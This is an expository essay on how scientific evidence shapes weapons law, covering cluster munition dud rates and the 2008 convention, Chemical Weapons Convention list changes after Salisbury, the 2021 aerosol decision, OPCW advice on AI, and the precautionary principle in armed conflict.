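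The phrase "unacceptable harm" left room for a treaty that banned only the worst types. A British paper proposed prohibiting bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism. In the CCW, Germany proposed ending the use of cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more, a rate that counted only armed duds. If one dud in ten is armed, roughly as in the Norwegian trial, a weapon could meet the German standard while almost 10% of its bomblets failed.

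In the CCW, states generally treated cluster munitions as lawful until someone proved otherwise. Anyone who wanted to ban the whole category had to show that civilian harm outweighed military advantage across the many ways armies might use it. The Oslo negotiators started from a definition that covered every munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions, and a state that wanted an exclusion had to explain why the weapon was acceptable. This put the burden of proof on the weapon's defenders, as stronger versions of the precautionary principle do, although cluster munitions had already been killing civilians for decades.

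The change also altered the effect of missing data. Between 1990 and 2005 Britain made no practical assessment of the humanitarian effects of its cluster munitions in combat, and its disposal teams did not collect the basic information needed to calculate failure rates. In 2005 an American defence advisory panel found no systematic method for recording how often US munitions failed in combat. Under the CCW approach, these gaps helped keep the weapons legal because critics could not prove their case, but in the Oslo Process the same gaps were a problem for governments that wanted an exemption.

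The M85 study appeared in late 2007, months after the Oslo Process had begun, and undermined the best argument for a broad exemption. If the most carefully made self-destructing bomblet left about 10% duds at the sites with good data, negotiators had little reason to trust the others. Borrie (2009) notes in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations, that France withdrew its "Ogre" shell, which held 63 self-destructing bomblets, from service in connection with signing the treaty.

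Defenders of cluster munitions argued that armies would replace them with other weapons that would also endanger civilians. There was little data to answer this reasonable objection, because nobody had comparable combat failure rates for the alternatives. During the Oslo Process, however, states that used cluster munitions rarely made a sustained case that the weapons were militarily necessary, which made the ban easier to agree on.

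Many of the biggest users and producers had stayed out of the Oslo process. According to Disarmament Insight, some delegations, especially European ones, hoped that the CCW could bind these states to a lower standard. CCW parties negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text and gave up on a protocol in 2011. The Oslo negotiators could reverse the burden of proof partly because the states most likely to resist were absent, but the treaty does not bind those states.

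### What Article 2 excludes

Article 2 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, those designed only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes any weapon with all five features in the table.

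| Required feature | The M85 in the shells found in Lebanon | Basis for the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 | A negotiated number |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg | 292 grams | A negotiated number |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target | No | A judgement that random scattering over an area is unacceptable |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | A burning delay | Partly data, since simpler mechanisms had failed in combat |
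| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | No | Mostly engineering: a dud that needs a battery cannot fire once the battery is flat |

The M85 fails every criterion, but the treaty sets no maximum dud rate. The negotiators chose the limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms as practical standards based on existing and expected technology, not on casualty figures. The field data discredited the 1% limit and so helped keep it out of the treaty, but had less influence on the rules that were adopted.

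The limit on numbers may still protect civilians better than a limit on the dud rate would. A weapon with nine submunitions leaves, on average, fewer than one dud even if 10% fail, while an MLRS rocket with 644 bomblets would leave about six at a failure rate of 1%. Inspectors can also check compliance by counting the submunitions, without a test range.

However, a manufacturer whose weapon has all five features does not have to show that it works in combat. King and colleagues considered these advanced weapons too expensive to test in the numbers needed for a statistically sound result. But Article 2 says the features are there "in order to avoid" indiscriminate area effects and the risks from duds, so a government could argue that a weapon with all five features is still banned if it leaves many duds. The treaty doesn't say how many duds that would take, so another government could reply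 that the five features are enough.

The Convention also requires parties to gather information. A party must survey and clear contaminated land within ten years, although it can ask for extensions. It must make every effort to collect reliable data on victims. If a party used cluster munitions on another party's territory before the treaty bound it, the Convention strongly encourages it to disclose the types, quantities and locations. The Lebanon team had to reconstruct this information from scrap metal.

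### When governments loosened the limits

The United States never joined the Convention. In June 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, its defence department adopted a policy barring American forces from using cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1% after 2018. The Oslo negotiators had rejected this kind of standard. In November 2017, a year before the deadline, the department dropped the requirement and allowed commanders to keep using older stocks until enough replacements were available.

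The department said it made the 2017 decision because replacements were not ready in sufficient numbers and American forces needed the weapons against massed enemies. It did not base the decision on new evidence that the old bomblets were safer. It also argued that using larger single warheads instead could do more harm to civilians, but it had made much the same argument in 2008. In 2023, when the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, it said that their dud rate was no higher than 2.35%. That figure came from tests, so the rate in combat may be higher, as it was for the M85.

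In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention. Its government cited Russia's war against Ukraine and argued that it could not safely give up a weapon useful against a large invading force.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has lost more members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had recommended withdrawal because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a party at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends.

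None of these governments justified its decision with new evidence that mines or cluster munitions harm civilians less than previously believed. They promised to keep following IHL when using the weapons. The war in Ukraine provided new evidence of how such weapons can help a defending army, and it changed these governments' view of the threat. Under the general rules, such a change could affect whether using the weapons is lawful, but a government bound by a treaty ban has to leave the treaty before it can use them. Both treaties require a departing state to explain its reasons in full, but neither gives anyone the power to reject them.

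The mine treaty still had roughly 160 parties after Poland left. Lithuania was one of the cluster treaty's 112 parties in 2024 and has since left. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty, and Ukraine is a party only to the mine treaty. The states that left are still bound by the general rules on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, so for them a dud rate measured in the field is again one fact to weigh against military advantage.

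## Chemical weapons lists and standing scientific advice

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is easier to update in response to new science than the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its 193 parties can add a chemical to its lists without ratifying the change, and the addition then binds all of them. If engineers showed that even nine submunitions leave too many duds, the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions would have to amend that treaty, and the new limit would bind only the states that accepted it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspects chemical plants and has a permanent board of scientists to advise it.

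### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the Convention defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

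The type and quantity of a chemical must also be consistent with its stated purpose, which gives inspectors something to check besides intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so it would struggle to justify storing several tonnes.

Waterworks all over the world use chlorine, which is on none of the Convention's lists. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of it on Douma in 2018. If they were right, the chlorine was a chemical weapon because of what the crew meant to do with it.

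The test of purpose also excludes weapons such as uranium rounds, and a study showing that dust from these rounds is more poisonous than people thought would not change that. The Convention covers a new poison from the day someone makes it as a weapon, but evidence that other weapons have toxic side effects does not bring them under the Convention.

The lists, called schedules, are in an annex. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or their precursors, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with considerable peaceful uses. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, and they strictly limit production and trade of Schedule 1 chemicals. They do not determine whether using a chemical as a weapon is legal.

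The Convention's ban is not limited to the chemicals on its lists, so a missing entry leaves a gap only in inspections. If the ban covered only listed chemicals, a government could invent a new nerve agent and use it lawfully until the other parties identified it and listed it. Keeping the ban separate from the lists also lowers the stakes when states negotiate over the lists, which probably makes it easier for them to accept changes they voted against.

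A recent dispute concerns epibatidine, a natural toxin that is not on the lists. Britain believes the toxin very likely killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) argues that the definition covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and that the lists already include a comparable toxin, saxitoxin. The wording of Article II clearly supports this position, though it does not help prove who poisoned Navalny.

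Inspectors mostly check listed chemicals, so a government that works secretly on an unlisted one is less likely to be caught. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) stresses this limitation of using lists to implement a general ban. Kelle, a former OPCW official, suggested that states reaffirm the purpose test at their 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

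### How the lists change

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very difficult to pass. A majority of all the parties must vote for it at a special conference, none may vote against it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The Convention's *Article XV* provides a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and states must use it for every change to the chemical lists. The table shows the steps and how they worked for the first such change, which the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed.

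| Step | Time limit | The first change |
|---|---|---|
| A state party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018, day 59 |
| The Executive Council, made up of 41 states, recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, day 90: adoption |
| Any state party may object to the recommendation | 90 days from receiving it | 9 April 2019: Russia objects |
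| After an objection, the conference of all parties decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019: adoption |
| The change takes effect for every party | Normally 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 |

The Council's recommendation to adopt or reject a proposal becomes final if no state objects. If any state objects, the full conference decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the votes cast. One state can therefore delay a change to the lists but can't veto it, whereas a single vote against an ordinary amendment defeats it.

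### The change after the Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury. It was a Novichok, one of a group of agents that the Soviet Union had developed. That summer Dawn Sturgess died from the same agent, which was in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal, but none was on the lists.

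This was partly because governments had kept quiet about them. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but did not try to have the agents listed, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping other countries to copy the weapons. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, but Kelle reports that it could not verify the claims in the open literature. A scientific board without access to secret information may therefore know less about a weapon than some of the governments it advises.

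After Salisbury, the Director-General asked the board for a study and governments for information. The board recommended that states consider changing the lists. Guatemala had already raised the idea in April 2018, and Russia wanted the Director-General to draft the changes. But only a state party can propose changes under Article XV, and none did until October, seven months after the poisoning.

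Russia submitted a rival package of five additions in November. The OPCW's staff found that one of them did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and in February 2019 the Council rejected the whole package. Burundi objected to the rejection and Russia objected to the adoption of the other proposal, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed addition in September, and the parties then approved both proposals together by consensus.

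Without objections, the first proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019. The objections delayed the change by roughly eight months but also led to a longer list, which included one more Novichok and two families of chemicals that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War. Russia could accept this list more easily than one containing only agents that others associated with Russia.

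States now had to declare facilities working with the newly listed chemicals and let inspectors in. Laboratories that make only very small amounts for research or medicine were exempt. The new duties also did not cover facilities that states had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks originated. If a chemical is listed late, the most useful site to inspect may already be gone.

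In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new lists took effect, Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning. OPCW tests identified a nerve agent that resembled some of the newly listed chemicals but was not listed. States had just spent about twenty months updating the lists, but they still had to rely on the general ban on chemical weapons.

### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes". Police may use tear gas, for example, though soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. It has no explicit rule on whether police may use stronger chemicals. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosolised anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the anaesthetic.

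Chemicals of this kind act on the central nervous system. Some, such as fentanyl, are used as medicines in hospitals, where an anaesthetist adjusts the dose and watches the patient's breathing, which nobody can do for a crowd. The Scientific Advisory Board found that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because they spread unevenly, people respond differently, and police need them to work fast. It also concluded that they do not meet the Convention's definition of a riot control agent.

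The conference of all parties adopted a decision based on these findings on 1 December 2021. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Australia, Switzerland and the United States initiated the decision, and OPCW (2021) lists 52 sponsors. The Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* reports the US State Department's count of 85 votes to 10. Fewer than half of the Convention's parties voted in favour, but the decision won well over two-thirds of the votes cast.

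Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the conference that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered, the state news agency TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, used in agriculture, medicine and other fields. The number is less of a problem than it sounds, because the decision covers only aerosols for law enforcement and doesn't affect other permitted uses. A police force could still reasonably ask for a list, but any list would have the same weakness as the schedules, since a chemist could look for a similar drug that wasn't on it.

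The State of Palestine (2021) abstained for a different reason. Its delegation was concerned about the Convention's procedural and substantive integrity, and did not object to prohibiting these aerosols.

The sponsors presented the decision as an interpretation of the Convention, so it changed no treaty text and required no ratification. A formal amendment would have failed with a single vote against it, and ten states voted against the decision. The Convention already required the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with a permitted purpose, and the board's findings gave states a factual reason to conclude that an aerosolised anaesthetic is not consistent with policing.

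Opponents can argue that this was a disguised amendment, because the treaty requires states to compare a chemical with its purpose in each case and the conference replaced that comparison with a blanket rule. Treaty law also gives the most weight to interpretations that all parties agree on, so a majority decision is weaker evidence of what the treaty means, especially for the states that voted against it. The interpretation still seems sound for the drugs known in 2021, because nobody had shown how to give a crowd a safe dose.

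The parties' understanding would be harder to defend if someone developed a drug with a wide safety margin. The parties anticipated this by recording that their understanding rests on the current state of science. They asked the board to keep reviewing the subject and to report at every review conference or more often. The decision stands until the parties change it.

### Scientists who advise but cannot decide

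The Scientific Advisory Board influenced both decisions, although its members, independent experts appointed by the Director-General, have no vote on the treaty or its lists. After Salisbury, the board recommended that states consider new entries, and three governments then wrote the first proposal. It influenced the 2021 decision more directly, because the parties included the board's findings in the text.

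The board has paid attention to artificial intelligence for years. It noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, gave AI a full section in its 2018 report and told the OPCW in 2023 to follow the field closely. The Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI on the board's recommendation, and it ran throughout 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 members from the board, universities and industry, and heard 26 presentations.

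The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, reports that AI tools already speed up legitimate chemistry and could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It also raises concerns about automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. If such work requires fewer skilled chemists in one place, the signs inspectors traditionally look for may become less useful.

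The group made 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW hire data scientists and use AI under human supervision to process states' declarations. It also recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of signs of misuse for national authorities, and contact companies that let the public use their chemistry software without checking who the users are. None of the recommendations would change the Convention or its lists. This makes sense for the ban itself, since a toxic chemical meant as a weapon is illegal whether a person or a program designed it. Inspections are more of a problem, because the lists that guide them cannot name a chemical that nobody has made yet.

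By late 2026 the group's work had given the OPCW a plan but had changed no rules. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, British diplomats said that the OPCW must anticipate the changes AI brings instead of reacting to them. They looked for substantial reform of inspections at the next review conference in 2028, five years after the board's 2023 warning.

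The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons created a Scientific Advisory Group in 2022. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, so no finding about their effects could make the ban stricter for its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The group advises on the risks and consequences of nuclear war and on matters such as how to verify disarmament. Its most visible result is a United Nations panel, separate from the treaty, set up to study the effects of nuclear war. The group recommended a new international study in 2023, and the General Assembly created the panel the following year.

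This panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027. It is studying the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the days after the explosions to decades later. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating it, and Britain argued that the devastating consequences were already well known. The destruction of a city is well known, but famine caused by smoke in the atmosphere is much less so, and estimates of it depend on how much burns and how high the soot rises.

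The panel has no power over any treaty and has not changed a rule so far, but its report could matter under the general rules of weapons law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, citing both the state of the law and "the elements of fact at its disposal". Better evidence that even a limited nuclear war would starve people in neutral countries would make it harder to argue that a government could limit the effects of nuclear weapons as the law requires.

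The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no scientific board. Like the chemical treaty, it bans by purpose, so it covers germs and toxins that were unknown when governments wrote it. But it has no lists and no inspectorate, and its parties review scientific developments mainly at their own meetings. In December 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, partly by designing a permanent mechanism for scientific advice. The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up an agreement that nearly all the others support.

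In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, tested what such a body might do by bringing 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to assess how AI might affect biological security. The experts produced a sample report and called for continuous review of AI trends. The trial is reasonable evidence that experts from many countries can produce useful advice at short notice. It could not settle the political questions, such as whether every government may send an expert and whether states should agree on scientific advice before they agree on verification.

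Those talks continued in 2026. In September the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) described its latest discussions on scientific advice for the treaty (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). In late November Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argued for measures to cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI. The parties had still not created the scientific body, so any government that wanted them to consider a new danger in biology had to raise the matter itself.

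## Whether precaution is a legal duty in war

Scientific advisers can warn governments about a weapon, but their warnings do not oblige an army to change anything. Some lawyers argue that customary law requires an army to take precautions as soon as it receives a credible but unproven warning, at least where the environment is at stake. The United States has resisted much of the law behind this argument for decades.

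### Rule 44

The argument that precaution is a legal duty in war rests mainly on Rule 44 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law. The rule requires armies to fight with "due regard" for the natural environment and to take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental damage to it. Its last sentence brings the precautionary principle into the law of war by stating that a lack of scientific certainty about the environmental effects of a military operation does not absolve a party from taking those precautions.

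The ICRC had good evidence for the duty of due regard, which appears in Australian and British military manuals and in the San Remo Manual, a guide to naval warfare adopted by lawyers and naval experts in 1994. The duty to take feasible precautions follows from the general duty to spare civilian objects, if forests and rivers count as civilian objects. The ICRC based the sentence on scientific uncertainty mainly on one of its own reports and on the International Court of Justice.

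In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case against France, which was about to resume nuclear tests under a Pacific atoll. New Zealand argued that France had to show beforehand that the tests would be safe. The Court dismissed the request because the old case had concerned tests in the atmosphere, but it said that states still had obligations to respect and protect the environment. In its opinion on nuclear weapons a year later, the Court wrote that this remark also applied to using such weapons in war. The ICRC inferred that the precautionary principle applied too, because it had been central to New Zealand's case. This inference is weak because the Court had never accepted New Zealand's argument.

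In a 1993 report to the UN General Assembly, the ICRC described the precautionary principle as emerging but generally recognised. It later pointed out that nobody had contested its analysis, though governments rarely feel obliged to answer ICRC reports. States' silence can be evidence of customary law, but the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that it counts only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

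In 2020 the ICRC restated the rule in guidelines on the natural environment. According to the ICRC's *Protecting the Environment during Armed Conflict*, Rule 1 contains the duty of due regard and Rule 8 the duty to take feasible precautions. Neither includes the sentence on scientific uncertainty, which now appears only in the commentary. The commentary also advises armies to assess the environmental effects of their ammunition whenever feasible, seek out reasonably available information, and consider less damaging alternatives.

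Hulme asked in *Taking care to protect the environment against damage* (2010) whether Rule 44 had removed the high threshold in Article 55 of Additional Protocol I, whose duty of care covers only widespread, long-term and severe damage. Rule 44 has no threshold, so it could apply to a single polluted stream. If Rule 44 is customary law, it protects the environment much more than the treaty does, which is a reason to ask for better evidence that states have accepted it.

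Courts have barely interpreted the duty of due regard, according to *The due regard principle in IHL* by CEOBS, a British charity that monitors environmental damage in wars. The position in civil wars is even less certain. Henckaerts explains in *Study on customary international humanitarian law* that the ICRC labelled some rules, including Rule 44, only "arguably" applicable in civil wars because less practice supported them.

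### Objections from the United States and others

The United States has objected mainly to the neighbouring Rule 45, which prohibits widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The ICRC accepts that the United States appears to be a "persistent objector" to that rule, meaning a state that opposes a customary rule while it is forming and so is not bound by it. France and Britain object to applying Rule 45 to nuclear weapons, and Israel reportedly does not regard the Protocol's environmental provisions as customary.

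*Protecting the environment in armed conflict* (Biggerstaff and Schmitt, 2023) traces the American position to the Vietnam War, when US aircraft sprayed about 20 million gallons of herbicide and destroyed more than five million acres of forest. The United States maintains that the spraying broke no rule of international law, and it has largely not accepted the special environmental rules that other states adopted afterwards.

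It does accept some limits. Biggerstaff and Schmitt show that it treats almost every part of the environment as property that armies may not wantonly destroy. It accused Iraq of breaking this rule in 1991, after Iraqi forces damaged or set fire to nearly 600 Kuwaiti oil wells and released 7 to 9 million barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf. But destruction is wanton only if it lacks a military purpose, so the rule does not restrict a militarily useful shell whose dust may be poisonous.

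The 27 principles on the environment and armed conflict that the ILC adopted in 2022 add little to the case for precaution. Principle 13 repeats the Protocol's duty of care, and Principle 14 applies the rules on precautions to the environment, but neither mentions scientific uncertainty. In its commentary, the Commission acknowledged that states disagree on whether the duty of care is customary law.

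Commenting on an earlier draft, the United States (2021) complained that the Commission had accepted the ICRC's study uncritically in many places and had written "shall" where no legal duty existed. It wanted more evidence of what armed forces do in operations. It also pointed out that a military manual may reflect policy rather than a belief about the law. A 2007 American naval handbook, for example, states that commanders "should" show due regard for the environment as far as military requirements permit, which reads more like advice than a legal duty.

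The United States also argued that IHL exists to protect human beings, and that some measures to protect nature could put people in more danger. If a government closes a large forest to soldiers, for example, it may have to put its bases closer to towns. This conflict can arise, but it is much less likely with contaminated soil and groundwater, where the same precautions protect both people and the environment.

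### The opinions of 1996 and 2025

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must take the environment into account when they assess whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. However, the judges did not believe that states had intended their environmental treaties to deprive them of the right of self-defence, and they found that environmental law did not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons.

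The Court was more explicit about precaution in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. It treated the precautionary approach as a guide to interpreting other rules, and held that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay in preventing significant environmental harm. But the judges were considering greenhouse gases and did not decide what the approach requires of an army in battle.

Some lawyers want to go much further than the Court. Policastro (2026), in *Universal Harm in Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, argues that states should owe the whole international community a duty to repair the damage that nuclear and uranium weapons do to people and ecosystems. He concedes that present law is insufficient for this, partly because the cause of an illness is so hard to prove.

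*The Natural Environment and Armed Conflict* (Harvard Law School PILAC, 2025) takes a more modest approach called systemic integration, in which lawyers interpret a treaty together with other rules that bind the same states. They could use environmental law and current science to decide what precautions an attack requires. Stefanik's *Restoring Humanity to Humanitarian Law* (2013) had proposed something similar to give commanders clearer guidance on uncertain and long-lasting harm and to make it easier for outsiders to challenge their decisions. This approach doesn't depend on a new rule of customary law, but American lawyers would reply that IHL is more specialised than environmental law and prevails if the two conflict.

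A simpler argument does not rely on environmental law. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders must weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" from an attack, and harm does not have to be certain to be expected. If a planner learns that there is a one in four chance that a warehouse contains toxic chemicals, she can't treat the risk to people nearby as zero. The same reasoning applies when the doubt is about how toxic a substance is rather than whether it is there. The disputed sentence in Rule 44 therefore adds little to the existing duty regarding harm to civilians, but matters more for damage to nature that affects no civilians.

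### Taking care in an attack and giving up a weapon

None of these arguments shows that a state must give up a weapon because of uncertain evidence. Rule 44 requires feasible precautions, and many states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

If enemy tanks are approaching a village and the defenders have only uranium rounds, they may fire them. If they have time, they should set their ambush away from the wells. If they also had tungsten rounds that would stop the tanks, they should consider using those instead. A duty to forgo the weapon would have required the army to dispose of its uranium rounds before the war, regardless of the consequences for the village.

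A weapons review would be the natural place for a duty of precaution, but Rule 32 of the ICRC guidelines only restates the obligation to check a new weapon against existing rules, including those on the environment. The guidelines do not oblige reviewers to reject a shell if they cannot tell whether its dust is harmful.

### The case for a wider duty

Some campaigners think that taking care in individual attacks is not enough. Weir (2012), in *Precaution in Practice*, a report for ICBUW that Norway's foreign ministry funded, argues that uranium munitions call for wider precautions. The armies that fire them get the military benefit, while civilians live with the residue long after the war. Those armies also often withhold their records of where they fired. Countries recovering from a war rarely have the money and equipment to clean up the residue. Weir adds that armed forces already take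 precautions for their own soldiers, by training them to avoid residue and monitoring their health.

The argument about records is the most persuasive because it holds even if the risk is small. A government can easily release its target coordinates, but a village doctor cannot reconstruct them. The argument that other people bear the harm depends on where the war is fought. American forces in Iraq left uranium residue in someone else's country, whereas Ukraine would mostly fire its uranium rounds on its own territory, so its government has good reason to care about the consequences. Long-lasting contamination is serious if the doses are high, but field surveys have mostly found low ones.

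Opponents can reply that international law permits states to act unless a rule forbids it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed". This is a strong objection to a general duty to give up suspect weapons, because states have never accepted one. It is much weaker against the duty to take care in an attack, since states have accepted that duty and the only dispute is about what it requires when the facts are uncertain.

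Proving that a weapon is safe may also be impossible. To show with 95% confidence that a disease affects fewer than one in a thousand exposed people, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 of them and find no cases. If the disease also has other causes, they would have to examine many more. Governments would therefore have to agree beforehand how large a risk the evidence must exclude, a difficulty that also arises in disputes about AI.

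Governments can use precautionary reasoning to justify starting a war. The American national security strategy of 2002 argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. The United States invaded Iraq the following year, largely because it suspected Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but its inspectors later found no stockpiles. If a large enough harm can justify acting on a small probability, a government that wants to attack will usually be able to describe such a harm. Defenders of precaution can answer that war is also a serious and irreversible harm, but then they have to count the harm that could follow from restricting a weapon too.

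### A replacement metal that caused tumours in rats

If armies gave up uranium rounds, most would probably use tungsten alloys. In 2005 John Kalinich and colleagues at the US Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute published an experiment on an alloy of about 91% tungsten, 6% nickel and 3% cobalt. Several countries had begun to use tungsten alloys because of concerns about uranium and lead, but scientists knew very little about what their fragments would do inside the body.

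The researchers imitated shrapnel wounds by implanting metal pellets, each 1 mm wide and 2 mm long, in the leg muscles of male rats. They used nickel for comparison because it was known to cause tumours, and tantalum because it is inert.

| Implanted pellets | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of tungsten alloy | 46 | All developed tumours, within four to five months |
| 4 of tungsten alloy | 46 | All developed tumours, but more slowly |
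| 20 of nickel | 36 | Tumours developed, but more slowly than with 20 alloy pellets |
| 20 of tantalum | 46 | No tumours |

The tumours were aggressive muscle cancers that spread quickly to the lungs. No rat with tantalum pellets developed one, so the alloy must have done more than irritate the muscle as any foreign object would. In the 2002 experiment with uranium fragments, by contrast, most of the rats did not develop such tumours.

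As with uranium, tumours in rats do not show that the alloy would cause cancer in wounded soldiers. The effect in rats seems to depend on which metals are mixed with the tungsten. In 2012 another American team found that pellets of tungsten, nickel and cobalt again caused tumours in rats, while pellets of pure tungsten or of tungsten, nickel and iron did not.

If governments had banned uranium rounds as a precaution in 2004 and their armies had switched to the cobalt alloy, they would have replaced a metal that doctors had monitored in wounded veterans for a decade with one whose effects in the body were almost unknown. The rat experiment does not cover dust or groundwater, which are the main concerns for civilians, but it is a good reason to test the likely replacement before restricting a weapon. Weir also recommended that states assess a wider range of military materials.

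### When expected harm justifies a restriction

Under one simple rule, the government should restrict a weapon when p × H > C, where p is the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the restriction.

In a hypothetical case, an army expects to fire a type of shell over the next ten years. If the shell's dust is harmful, it will cause illness and clean-up costs worth €1 billion, spread evenly over the decade. A replacement would cost an extra €30 million over the same period. The government should replace the shell if the probability of harm is above 3%, because the expected harm is then greater than the extra cost. At 5%, for example, the expected harm is €50 million, but at 1% it is only €10 million and the government should keep the shell.

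Evidence about a disputed weapon will seldom be good enough to distinguish a 5% chance of harm from a 1% chance, so in practice the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. The calculation also has to include harm from the replacement. If the new metal had a 3% chance of doing the same damage, replacing the shell would cost €60 million in all, half of it expected harm. The government would then do better to keep the original shell, even with a 5% chance that its dust was harmful.

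The government could also adopt a provisional restriction, a limit set under uncertainty with a duty to gather evidence and review it. Suppose it suspends the shell for two years at a cost of €6 million, and spends €2 million on a study of people who live where the army has already fired it. Assume the study always gives the right answer. If the dust is harmless, the army can use the shell again. If it is harmful, the government pays €24 million to replace the shell for the remaining eight years. The government could also run the same study while the army continues to fire it.

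| Policy | Expected total cost if the probability of harm is 5% | Expected total cost if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep firing, with no study | €50 million | €10 million |
| Replace the shell for all ten years | €30 million | €30 million |
| Keep firing during the study | €13.2 million | €4.2 million |
| Suspend the shell during the study | €9.2 million | €8.2 million |

At 5%, suspending the shell is the cheapest policy. It costs less than a third as much as permanent replacement because the army will probably resume using the shell. At 1%, the study is still worth paying for, but the suspension is not, because it would cost €6 million to prevent an expected €2 million of harm.

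These results depend heavily on the quality of the study. Suppose instead that it would miss real harm 46% of the time and raise a false alarm 3% of the time, like the hypothetical leukaemia survey of children near old battlefields. A mistaken all-clear would put a harmful shell back into use for eight years. At 5%, the expected cost of suspending the shell would rise to €27.7 million, only slightly less than the cost of replacing it immediately.

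### Provisional restrictions in practice

International trade law already has a rule of this kind. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may provisionally restrict imports when the scientific evidence is insufficient. It must then seek more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

Weapons law has no equivalent, but governments have sometimes acted similarly. Norway kept its moratorium on M85 bomblets while it tested them. In April 1970 the US Defense Department suspended the use of Agent Orange, the main herbicide in Vietnam, after laboratory tests linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in animals, and it never lifted the suspension.

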